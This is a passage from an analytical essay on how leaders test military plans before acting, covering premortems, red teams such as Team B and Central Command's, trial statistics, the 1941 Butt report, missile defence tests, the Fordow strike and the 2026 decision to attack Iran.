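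The best-known number about premortems is probably wrong. In a 2007 article in Harvard Business Review, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes correctly by 30 per cent. He was citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who had asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, but whether it was in the past or the future made little difference once certainty was the same. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they correctly predicted anything. Their result supports telling planners "the raid has failed" rather than "the raid might fail" if the aim is a longer list of possible causes.

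Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group did a premortem, while the others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did none of these. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any other method.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the experiment could not establish that because nobody knew how likely the flu plan was to work. Planners are usually too confident, so the effect is probably welcome on average, but an hour spent imagining failure would presumably make people less confident in a good plan too. If a premortem lowers the officers' estimate for the raid from 70 to 60 per cent, the estimate falls below the prime minister's threshold of two thirds,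 and she may be about to make a false rejection. She should ask the officers which step of the plan now looks weaker and why. If they can name one, they may be able to fix it and estimate again. Otherwise, the lower number may reflect only a change of mood.

None of these experiments followed real decisions to see whether plans turned out better after being challenged. They are reasonable evidence that challenging a plan produces more ideas and lowers confidence, but only indirect evidence that it prevents failed raids.

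### Was bin Laden in the house?

In spring 2011, CIA analysts believed that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had traced one of his couriers there, but nobody had identified bin Laden himself. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) examines the debate that followed, in which estimates of the chance that he was there ran from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent.

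The highest figure came from a CIA officer who had worked on the case for years. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 per cent. In late April Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a red team of analysts new to the case review the evidence. According to Peter Bergen's book *Manhunt* (2012), Leiter had warned the White House that if the raid went badly, an inquiry would ask why nobody had done this. The red team's lowest estimate was 40 per cent.

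President Obama found the spread of numbers confusing and told his advisers that the chance was about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have done better. Someone who has to decide now can always reduce a range of probabilities to one by weighting each estimate according to how credible it is. If Obama had found estimates of 95, 80, 60 and 40 per cent equally credible, he should have used their average, about 69 per cent. If he had trusted the 40 per cent estimate twice as much as each of the others, he should have used 63 per cent.

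The average probability is enough because expected value rises linearly with probability. In the hostage raid example, the invented values were 100 for success and −200 for failure. If 40 and 95 per cent are equally credible estimates of the chance of success, acting is worth 40 − 120 = −80 at the lower estimate and 95 − 10 = 85 at the higher, an average of 2.5. The average probability, 67.5 per cent, also gives 67.5 − 65 = 2.5. The disagreement matters only if the leader can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts who express high or low "confidence" to explain how far new information might move their estimate.

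Averaging suits experts who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Morell told Obama that this was why the analysts' estimates varied. Recent successes against al-Qaeda had made some confident, while others remembered how wrong the agency had been about Iraq's weapons. If two analysts have separate evidence, the average can be too cautious. Suppose each starts at 50 per cent and independently finds evidence that raises the estimate to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Together, the two findings imply odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, but the average is still 80 per cent.

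The red team tested the premise that bin Laden was in the compound, not whether the commandos could carry out the raid. To estimate the chance that the raid would kill or capture him, Obama still had to multiply the probability that bin Laden was there by the probability that the raid would succeed if he was. If the second was, say, 85 per cent, an estimate of 69 per cent for the first gives about 59 per cent overall. Commandos found bin Laden in the compound on 2 May and killed him. This doesn't prove that the officer who said 95 per cent was the better judge, because events with a 40 per cent chance still happen 40 per cent of the time.

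### Team B

Outside challengers can also make an estimate worse. In the mid-1970s, members of the president's intelligence advisory board complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and ambitions. They had some reason for concern, because in the 1960s the agency had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders write competing assessments from the same secret evidence. Three panels did so, and "Team B" usually refers to the one on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

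The panel's report acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The panel made at least one fair criticism, that CIA analysts tended to assume Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But its own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and according to the historian Anne Hessing Cahn the real number was 235. It also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, a claim that no evidence could have counted against.

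The official estimate that followed was more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than earlier ones. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's major estimates from 1974 to 1986 had all overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. These errors began before Team B, so Pipes and his colleagues didn't cause all of them, but they pushed the agency further in the same direction.

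The exercise also lacked much of what the Army school later taught. No independent jury heard the two sides. When the teams met to argue, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to face some of the most experienced debaters in Washington. No third team argued that the threat was smaller than the CIA believed. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies quotes the commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq, which wanted groups to take contrarian positions, "not just ones that take a harder line".

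A leader testing a feasibility claim can make the same mistake by appointing only sceptics. In 1962 the useful challenge to the Air Force came from civilians who suspected that a small strike on Cuba was more feasible than the officers claimed. If the prime minister picks red team members for their known views on the raid, she will learn little from their report that she could not have predicted.

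### Challenges that nobody has to answer

A red team that the planners have captured can do more harm than having none. Suppose the prime minister puts the chance that a raid is workable at two thirds, and that a good red team objects to 70 per cent of unworkable plans and 20 per cent of workable ones. If the team objects, her estimate should fall to 36 per cent. If it approves, the odds of 2 to 1 rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, and her estimate should rise to 84 per cent. A captured team approves everything, so its approval should leave her estimate at two thirds. If she doesn't know the team is captured, she will still raise her estimate to 84 per cent.

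The UK Ministry of Defence gives the same warning about devil's advocates whom planners don't take seriously. People trust a plan more when it appears to have survived a test, even if the test was only "lip service". Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organisations outside the armed forces also often adopt red teaming "for optics".

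Alexandra Gerber, now a researcher at RAND, served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. The planners accepted that the team might be right but did not change the plans. Nobody could start a formal contingency plan without an order, nobody had an incentive to complicate the work, and no rule required anyone to show decision-makers the alternatives.

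The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. Gerber, a member of the team, recalls two challenges that proved right but does not say how many others proved wrong. Even if every challenge had been right, the findings would not have helped unless they reached a commander who had to respond. The planners of the 1980 rescue had no independent reviewers. Central Command had them but made little use of their findings.

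Since 2015, a directive has required analysts at the intelligence agencies to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set those alternatives aside. Gerber proposes that military planners follow the same rule and that red teams present their findings directly to the commander. A commander could still reject a sound objection, but would have to give a reason that others could check later.

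### The end of the Army's school

The US Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004, after planning failures in Iraq. Within a decade many of the military's major commands had red teams. The Army closed the school in 2021 and named no successor. Oren (2026) reports in *Maximize Your Returns* that the Army withdrew the school's $2.5 million in funding that October and spent it on other priorities. In September 2024 an official database listed 235 red team positions across the Army, including the reserves. Many commands have kept "red cells", which play the enemy in exercises but do not question their own side's reasoning, so a plan that does well against them can still rest on a false assumption about an ally.

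Britain has moved away from formal red teams as well, though less abruptly. In the 2021 edition of its handbook, the Ministry of Defence put more emphasis on a "red team mindset", meaning quick techniques that anyone can use, because separate teams take time to form and many organisations lack the staff for them.

Two articles published in 2026 argue for a revival. Oren wants trained red team members in every Army headquarters down to the battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The evidence for this expansion is thin. It includes a retired general's recollection of the 1989 invasion of Panama and the Allied deception before the Normandy landings. Both operations succeeded before the school existed, and neither is compared with similar operations that lacked a red team. Gerber would give permanent teams only to commands that plan continuously for complex wars. Other planners would get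 some training, perhaps as little as two hours for beginners, and every plan review would include a compulsory check of the plan's assumptions. Forecasts could prompt extra checks when an ally's army or government began to look weaker than the plan assumed.

A graduate of the school takes the opposite view. The blogger logos52, in *On Red Team's Closure*, still values what the course taught but considers the closure "100% justified". Its methods needed long workshops and trained facilitators, and in practice they often slowed decisions because leaders began to worry about events that nobody had foreseen. The blogger would have kept about a fifth of the programme. AI models can now produce dozens of objections to a plan in minutes, on this view, and the scarce skill is judging which of them matter. (The post also links the closure to the Trump administration, which had left office nine months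 before October 2021.)

Gerber draws nearly the opposite lesson from AI, because AI tools used in planning may add biases and untested assumptions. Both views could be right. Easily produced objections would help a staff that had run out of ideas, but Central Command's red team had already supplied good objections, and the staff had no procedure for acting on them.

Gerber answers the concern about delay by arguing that finding a false assumption during an operation takes far more time than finding it beforehand. That is true when the plan has a serious fault, but less persuasive when the plan is sound or the hostages may not live another week. Gerber also wants the Department of Defense to study which kinds of red team work best before it invests in them. Commands could start by recording the planners' estimates before and after each challenge, and later scoring both against what happened.

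## Trials, rehearsals and measured results

A leader can order a trial when there isn't time to wait for real operations to show whose estimates are good. Soldiers can blow open copies of a target's door, and an air force can bomb a copy of a target bunker. The result doesn't depend on who argues better, as it does in a debate between planners and a red team. But people often run too few trials to support their later claims, under conditions that favor the plan.

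### How many successes are enough?

Suppose the prime minister's officers say that their explosive charge opens a steel door at least 95 per cent of the time, and that it has just worked in all ten trials. If its true reliability were only 90 per cent, the chance of ten successes in a row would still be 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The trials therefore do little to distinguish a charge that meets the claim from one that doesn't.

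To support the claim with what statisticians call 95 per cent confidence, the officers need a run so long that a charge no better than 95 per cent reliable would manage it at most one time in 20. At that reliability the chance of n successes in a row is 0.95ⁿ, so they need

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

That means 59 trials without a failure. For 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, the condition is 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.1, which gives 22. Other claims need very different numbers:

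| Reliability claimed | Straight successes for 90% confidence | Straight successes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |

A single failure is expensive. If one of the trials fails, the officers need 93 in total instead of 59.

Running the same calculation backwards gives a rule that needs no table. After n trials with no failure, the highest failure rate f that is still plausible satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) ≈ −3, and for small f, ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, so f ≈ 3/n. By this rule, the space shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight.

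People can easily misread "95 per cent confidence" as a 95 per cent probability that the claim is true. Suppose the prime minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the charge is excellent, with 99 per cent reliability, and a 90 per cent chance that it is mediocre, with 90 per cent reliability. The charge then works 22 times in a row. An excellent charge would do this 80 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 10 per cent of the time, so her estimate that it is excellent should rise to about 47 per cent. That is a large increase, but she should still think the charge is slightly more likely to be mediocre.

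For a whole raid with a threshold of two thirds, eight realistic rehearsals without a failure would be persuasive. The planners of the 1980 hostage rescue never rehearsed with the whole force. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the real operation. If the 59 charges came from one batch and the soldiers used them all on dry days, their success would show little about other batches or about use in rain.

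### Where the bombs fell in 1941

Someone also has to check whether each attempt succeeded, and the people who made it may not know. In the summer of 1941, British bombers were attacking Germany by night. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* quotes a briefing in which the Royal Air Force (RAF) told the Cabinet that "a large proportion" of the bombs were hitting their targets. The evidence was mostly the crews' own reports.

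Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked a young civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, to check. Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground during the attack. Butt took 633 target photographs from June and July, worked with what they showed of the aircraft's position, and compared it with the crews' claims. He counted an aircraft as reaching the target if it came within five miles. This was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. The results, circulated on 18 August, were these:

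| Aircraft recorded as attacking the target | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Some accounts give an overall figure of one in five, which is the share of all aircraft sent out, including those whose crews never claimed to have attacked.

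The crews may have believed their own reports. They navigated largely by compass, speed and a wind forecast over a blacked-out country, and a crew that was 20 miles off course would see fires below and report a hit. Nobody corrected them, so they had no chance to improve. The breakdown by conditions is more useful than the average because it separates moonlit attacks on the French coast, which often worked, from attacks on the Ruhr, which hardly ever did. An officer who had flown only the easy raids could have sincerely vouched for a method that failed over the Ruhr.

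Senior RAF officers objected. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, doubted that so few accurate aircraft could have caused the damage he believed Germany had suffered. Others argued that a photograph without the target in it did not prove that the crew had missed, and that the photographs covered only a small part of the bombing. With 633 photographs, chance would move the overall figure by only about four percentage points either way. The sample could still have been unrepresentative, but the true results could then have been worse than the figures showed, for example if squadrons gave the cameras to their best crews. Peirse's objection relied on damage estimates that nobody had checked as carefully as Butt had checked the photographs. Cherwell thought the figures, even if inexact, were striking enough to make better navigation urgent.

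Bomber Command gained a section of scientists to study its operations that autumn, a radio navigation system called Gee in March 1942, and a specialist force to find and mark targets in August. But the Air Staff also changed its targets. In September 1941 it calculated, from the damage German bombs had done to British cities, that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 large German towns, and in February 1942 it directed Bomber Command to aim at built-up areas. The measurement had shown that a targeted intervention was infeasible with the methods of the time. The government responded partly by improving the methods and partly by giving up on precision, which killed a great many civilians.

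### An enemy who can read the test results

An opponent, unlike a steel door, may change in response to rehearsals and can choose the conditions under which the plan works worst. For example, a defence might stop 95 per cent of plain warheads but only 20 per cent of those that travel with decoys. It could pass 59 tests against plain warheads, and the results would give the enemy a reason to use decoys. Averaging results from both kinds of test would not help much, because the enemy decides which kind of attack to launch.

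The United States has spent decades developing defenses against intercontinental missiles. Its only system for defending the whole country against them, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" designed to collide with a warhead in space. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, 11 of the 20 intercept tests since 1999 succeeded.

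The success rate was 55 per cent, but with only 20 tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. The tests also covered kill vehicles of different designs, so even this range is a poor estimate for any particular interceptor. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), it would take dozens of tests to establish the system's reliability with confidence. At the average pace so far, 59 tests would take about 74 years, and at $200 million to $300 million each, they would cost $12 billion to $18 billion.

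Operators would make up for low reliability by firing four or five interceptors at each object. If each interceptor has an independent 0.55 chance of success, four together have a chance of 1 − 0.45⁴, or 96 per cent. Against ten missiles, the chance of stopping every one would be 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent. This would use 40 of the 44 interceptors. The American Physical Society points out that the failures may not be independent, because a shared design flaw or a convincing decoy would defeat all four interceptors at once. Decoys also use up interceptors, since a light balloon in space has no air to slow it and follows the same path as a warhead. At four interceptors per object, the whole force can engage only 11 objects, so a single missile that released a warhead and 11 convincing balloons would present more targets than the force could engage.

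The tests have hardly addressed this problem. When a test included decoys, the testers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. For every successful intercept, they had picked a time when the sun would light the target against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. The system has fired more than one interceptor at a target in only one test and has never faced several missiles at once. The physicists therefore conclude that the system does not work reliably even in scripted tests and would probably do worse in battle.

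Early tests of any machine should be easy, because engineers need to know whether it works at all before making the tests harder. But the American Physical Society also notes that the Missile Defense Agency, which builds and tests the system, regards tests as a way to show adversaries that their missiles will fail. That gives the agency a reason to avoid tests it might fail. In addition, a presidential deadline in 2004 led the Pentagon to install most interceptors before their design had succeeded in a single intercept.

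The Missile Defense Agency is more optimistic. In its *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2012), it counted 54 successes in 68 attempts and said that testing had given it "confidence". This 79 per cent success rate combines results from several systems, including some built to stop shorter-range missiles, so it covers much more than the defence of American cities. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the agency also disputed the physicists' conclusions when the first edition of their study came out. The Pentagon's independent test office has repeatedly criticised the tests as unrealistic, but in 2024 it judged that the system, with all its planned sensors, had shown it could stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That is a much weaker claim than that the defence is reliable, but it could be enough for a leader who mainly fears a single missile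 launched in haste.

### Golden Dome and the office that checks the tests

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller powers. That May he announced that it would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term (Science News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*). *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) quotes his promise of "forever ending" the missile threat.

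The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their engines were still burning and before they could release decoys. Because satellites keep moving and a missile burns for only three to five minutes, hundreds of interceptors must circle the Earth for one to be close enough at any moment. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping a single North Korean solid-fuel missile this way would take at least 1,600 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000. The study did not cover the larger forces of Russia or China.

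General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied to such doubts in July 2025 that the physics of every element was proven, but that industry had yet to prove it could build space-based interceptors cheaply enough and in large enough numbers. This concedes a good deal, because the physicists' main argument about interceptors in orbit concerns numbers. Showing that each element works also doesn't show that thousands of them will work together against an enemy who launches many missiles at once. Supporters also cite Israel's Iron Dome, but that system stops slow, short-range rockets inside the atmosphere, and a single miss there does not destroy a city. The strongest case for Golden Dome, more modest than Trump's, is that a partial defence might deter an attack or limit the damage from one. The physicists acknowledge these possible benefits but leave them outside their study.

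Someone without a stake in the programme should judge the tests. Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that officials who were not buying a weapon would report on whether it worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found that some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law. He argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress, including Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that so few people could not oversee hundreds of programmes, and that soldiers would discover the weapons' faults in combat.

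Hegseth's argument has some merit, because the armed services run their own tests and a second review that merely repeats them adds cost and delay. But a second group of testers is redundant only if it would miss the same faults as the first, and the office's record on missile defence suggests it would not. It called the tests unrealistic and the computer simulations inadequate but still endorsed the system against simple attacks, so it neither approved nor rejected everything. The annual saving is roughly the price of one missile defence test. A missed fault in a $175 billion system could easily cost more, though nobody has published an estimate of how many faults the smaller office will miss.

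### What happened at Fordow

On 22 June 2025 American B-2 bombers attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain south of Tehran. Few targeted interventions have had so much preparation. In the Pentagon's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency began studying the site in 2009 and a colleague soon joined the work. They realised that no American bomb could reach the plant, and worked with industry on one that could, the 30,000-pound GBU-57. Engineers fired hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-size bombs on what Caine called "extremely realistic targets".

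No test could reproduce the whole target. An agency official says in The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*, "Obviously, we did not build Fordow in the United States and test it." The agency built a test site meant to represent such targets, measured the bomb's effects there, and used the results in computer models of Fordow. The official would not say how closely the test conditions matched the real ones. The claim that the strike would work therefore depended both on the tests and on the models that extended their results to the mountain at Fordow.

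The bombers dropped 12 of these bombs down two shafts at Fordow and two on the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, but according to Caine, whose briefing FDD (2025) summarises, this did not make the bombs less effective. He said that all the weapons guided to their targets and functioned as designed. On their own, 14 successes out of 14 would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the bomb is at least about 81 per cent reliable. Together with the test drops, whose full results are secret, they make it likely that the bomb works.

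Caine added that the intelligence agencies, not the military, assess the damage. Trump and Hegseth, less cautiously, said that the strike had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to people familiar with an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, it had found a setback of only a few months. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* notes that the agency held this judgement with low confidence, as is usual so soon after an attack. Hegseth responded by citing CIA and Israeli assessments of severe damage that would take years to repair. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told a French broadcaster that Fordow's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were no longer working. The Pentagon later put the setback at up to two years, according to Middle East Eye.

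Some of this disagreement was about what to measure. A country can lose the use of a plant for years and still be a few months from a bomb if it has kept enough enriched uranium and has spare centrifuges elsewhere. In July 2025 a defence official told reporters that the full damage assessment was still some time away, but said "we concluded that we were successful in achieving the objective" (The Washington Times, 2025). Claiming success before the full assessment makes sense only if the objective was to hit the intended points.

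There is now fairly good evidence that Fordow and Natanz stopped enriching. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, wrote to the Senate that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no repair or reconstruction of the damaged facilities since June 2025 (Bloomberg, *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites*, 2026). He was relying on satellite pictures, which cannot show what is happening underground. In February the agency had reported regular activity that it could not explain at bombed sites.

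It is much less clear whether the strikes stopped Iran from building a bomb. Before them, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), from June, acknowledges that the agency cannot provide any information on the current size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or on how many centrifuges it has. Its inspectors have never seen a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan and do not know exactly where it is. In March the agency estimated that slightly more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz, but it could not check.

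Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) report in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that American intelligence agencies think Iran would need about a year to build a weapon, an estimate that the renewed war of 2026 did not change. A summary of their article puts the estimate before June 2025 at nine months, though other accounts give three to six. On these figures, the strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb. The actual delay could be much longer, because Iran might not try, or might fear another attack.

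The strikes also made their own results harder to measure. Before June 2025 inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. They stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them from Iran for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation in early July, and inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). A leader comparing a strike with doing nothing should count this loss of knowledge as a disadvantage of striking. It also hinders the bomb's designers, who were hoping to compare their model's predictions with the damage underground.

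Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that American officials have hurried to test munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57, with a site in Iran called Pickaxe Mountain in mind. In November a Washington research institute published a report on another Iranian tunnel complex, begun about six months after the strike. The complex's purpose is unknown, and it may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But 15 years of tests against one mountain are weaker evidence about another, particularly if its builders have studied what happened to the first.

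## Weighing the result against the cost of delay

The engineers who designed a bomb for Fordow had 15 years to test it. A prime minister whose officers want to rescue hostages may have only days to test their plan, and she must decide whether a test is worth the delay.

### The value of information

Suppose again that a successful raid is worth 100, that a failed one is worth −200, and that the officers put the chance of success at 70 per cent. Launching the raid at once is then worth 70 − 60 = 10. The prime minister could order a full rehearsal first. Suppose that 90 per cent of plans that would work pass such a rehearsal, and so do 20 per cent of plans that wouldn't. If she launches the raid only after a pass, the expected value is

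(0.7 × 0.9 × 100) − (0.3 × 0.2 × 200) = 63 − 12 = 51.

The rehearsal is therefore worth 51 − 10 = 41, and she should order it if she expects to lose less than that from the delay and the risk of exposure. It catches 80 per cent of bad plans, which saves 0.3 × 0.8 × 200 = 48 by avoiding failed raids, but it also rejects 10 per cent of good ones, which loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7. Even a perfect test would be worth only 60, so she should never accept a larger loss than that to test this plan.

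Information has this value only if it can change what she does. A pass raises her estimate from 70 to 91 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 23 per cent, below her threshold of two thirds. If she had started at 95 per cent, a failure would still leave her at 70, and she should launch the raid anyway. If she had started at 20 per cent, a pass would raise her only to 53, and she should still refuse. This rehearsal can change a sensible decision only if she starts between about 31 and 94 per cent. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds mark the equivalent range for doctors deciding whether to order a test.

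A test is also worthless to a leader who has already made up her mind. If the chance that she would call off the raid after a failed rehearsal is only one in four, the rehearsal is worth about 10 instead of 41.

She may also lose the chance to act if she waits. Suppose there is a probability q that the captors move the hostages during the rehearsal, and that she would find out and cancel. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × 51, which is more than 10 as long as q is below about 80 per cent. Waiting is harder to justify when the plan already looks good. At an initial 90 per cent, acting at once is worth 70 and rehearsing first is worth 77, so a 10 per cent chance of losing the opportunity makes waiting the worse choice.

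A leak she doesn't notice is far more dangerous. If the rehearsal alerts the captors and she launches the raid anyway, she loses 200 instead of gaining 100. If the probability of such a leak is r, rehearsing first is worth 51 − (0.63 × 300)r, or 51 − 189r, which falls to 10 when r is about 22 per cent. She can therefore accept a much higher risk that the hostages will visibly disappear than that the captors will prepare without her noticing. This partly excuses the planners of the 1980 rescue for avoiding a full rehearsal.

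An officer who tells her it is now or never is making a claim about q. She should ask how he knows and which part of the plan can't wait.

### Four aims, assessed overnight

In February 2026 President Trump took a little over two weeks to decide on a war with Iran. The fullest account comes from Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman of The New York Times. The Indian Express' *How Trump pushed the US into Israel’s bid for ‘regime change’* and Ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran* summarise their report without naming the people who described the closed meetings.

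On 11 February Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that a joint attack could bring down the Islamic Republic. The Israelis forecast that the attack would destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks, and that the regime would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, the passage for about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. They also said that Iran was unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries, and that bombing, with help from Israel's spies, could set off an uprising.

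Overnight, American officials divided this proposal into four aims: killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei; crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours; prompting a popular uprising; and installing a secular government. They judged the first two achievable and the last two detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump that the scenarios for regime change were "farcical". He added that it might happen, but nobody should treat it as an achievable objective. General Caine said the Israelis habitually "oversell". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem", and remained interested in the first two aims.

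At a final meeting on 26 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they shouldn't attack if the goal was regime change, but could if the goal was to degrade Iran's missiles. Trump gave the order the next day, and the attack began on 28 February.

### Forecasts, warnings and results

Most of the evidence about the warnings Trump received comes from anonymous officials. Once a war is going badly, people who advised on it have a motive to say they predicted this, so reports from before the results were known deserve more weight. Ynet's *officials warned Trump that Iran strike is 'high risk, high reward'* carries one such report, which Reuters published as the war began. One unnamed American official said that briefers had warned of significant American casualties but had also raised the possibility of a historic shift in the region in America's favour. Another said the briefers had warned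 that missile attacks on several American bases could overwhelm the air defences.

Iran did attack those bases, along with hotels, airports and energy facilities in the Gulf states. In March Trump said, "Nobody expected that." Intelligence assessments had listed such attacks as possible but not certain, according to an official and two other unnamed sources in NDTV's *Trump Claims Surprise Over Iran Retaliation Against Gulf Allies Despite Warning*. By late August the war had killed 18 American service members and an estimated 3,000 Iranians, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026).

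The forecast about the strait was wrong too. Kurdistan24's *WSJ: Trump Was Warned Iran Might Close Strait of Hormuz* summarises a March report in The Wall Street Journal, again based on unnamed sources, that Caine had told Trump in several briefings that Iran might try to block the strait with mines, drones and missiles. Trump thought that Iran would give in first, and that American forces could deal with a blockade if it didn't. Within about two weeks Iran had halted almost all shipping there. About 138 vessels a day used the strait in 2025. In late November 2026 the US Navy was helping about 32 a day to cross, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), although the two counts cover different kinds of traffic.

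On 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. CBS News' *Live Updates* puts oil prices that day at well over 30 per cent above their pre-war level. The White House maintains that the shipping lanes are open and safe and that oil exports from the Gulf have rebounded.

The results for Iran's missiles are mixed. In April the White House announced that the arsenal and the factories had been "razed". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) cites both this claim and a Defense Intelligence Agency judgement from the same month that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. An American estimate in November put Iran's stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's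 Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles*, though officials acknowledged the estimate was not fully reliable.

The attack killed Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him, and no uprising has removed the government. Before the war, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Trump that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported this in August, citing unnamed people, and The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarises its report. That month Rezaei suggested that Iran might need to reconsider its rejection of nuclear weapons, according to Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026). His remark fits Gabbard's warning, but it doesn't show that Iran has decided to build a bomb.

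Military leaders had also warned about weapons stocks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) cites a September estimate by the Congressional Budget Office that the United States had probably used between half and two thirds of its stock of certain missile interceptors. Replacing some of them would take at least five years. The same month, Trump said the country had more munitions than it could ever think of using.

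### How the two governments defend the war

The administration judges the war by its military objectives. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), Caine lists three: destroying Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and the industry that would let it rebuild. He says American forces achieved them in 38 days, within the four to six weeks that Trump, according to his press secretary, forecast from the beginning. The White House counts 150 Iranian warships destroyed. In November Hegseth called the result a "historic military victory".

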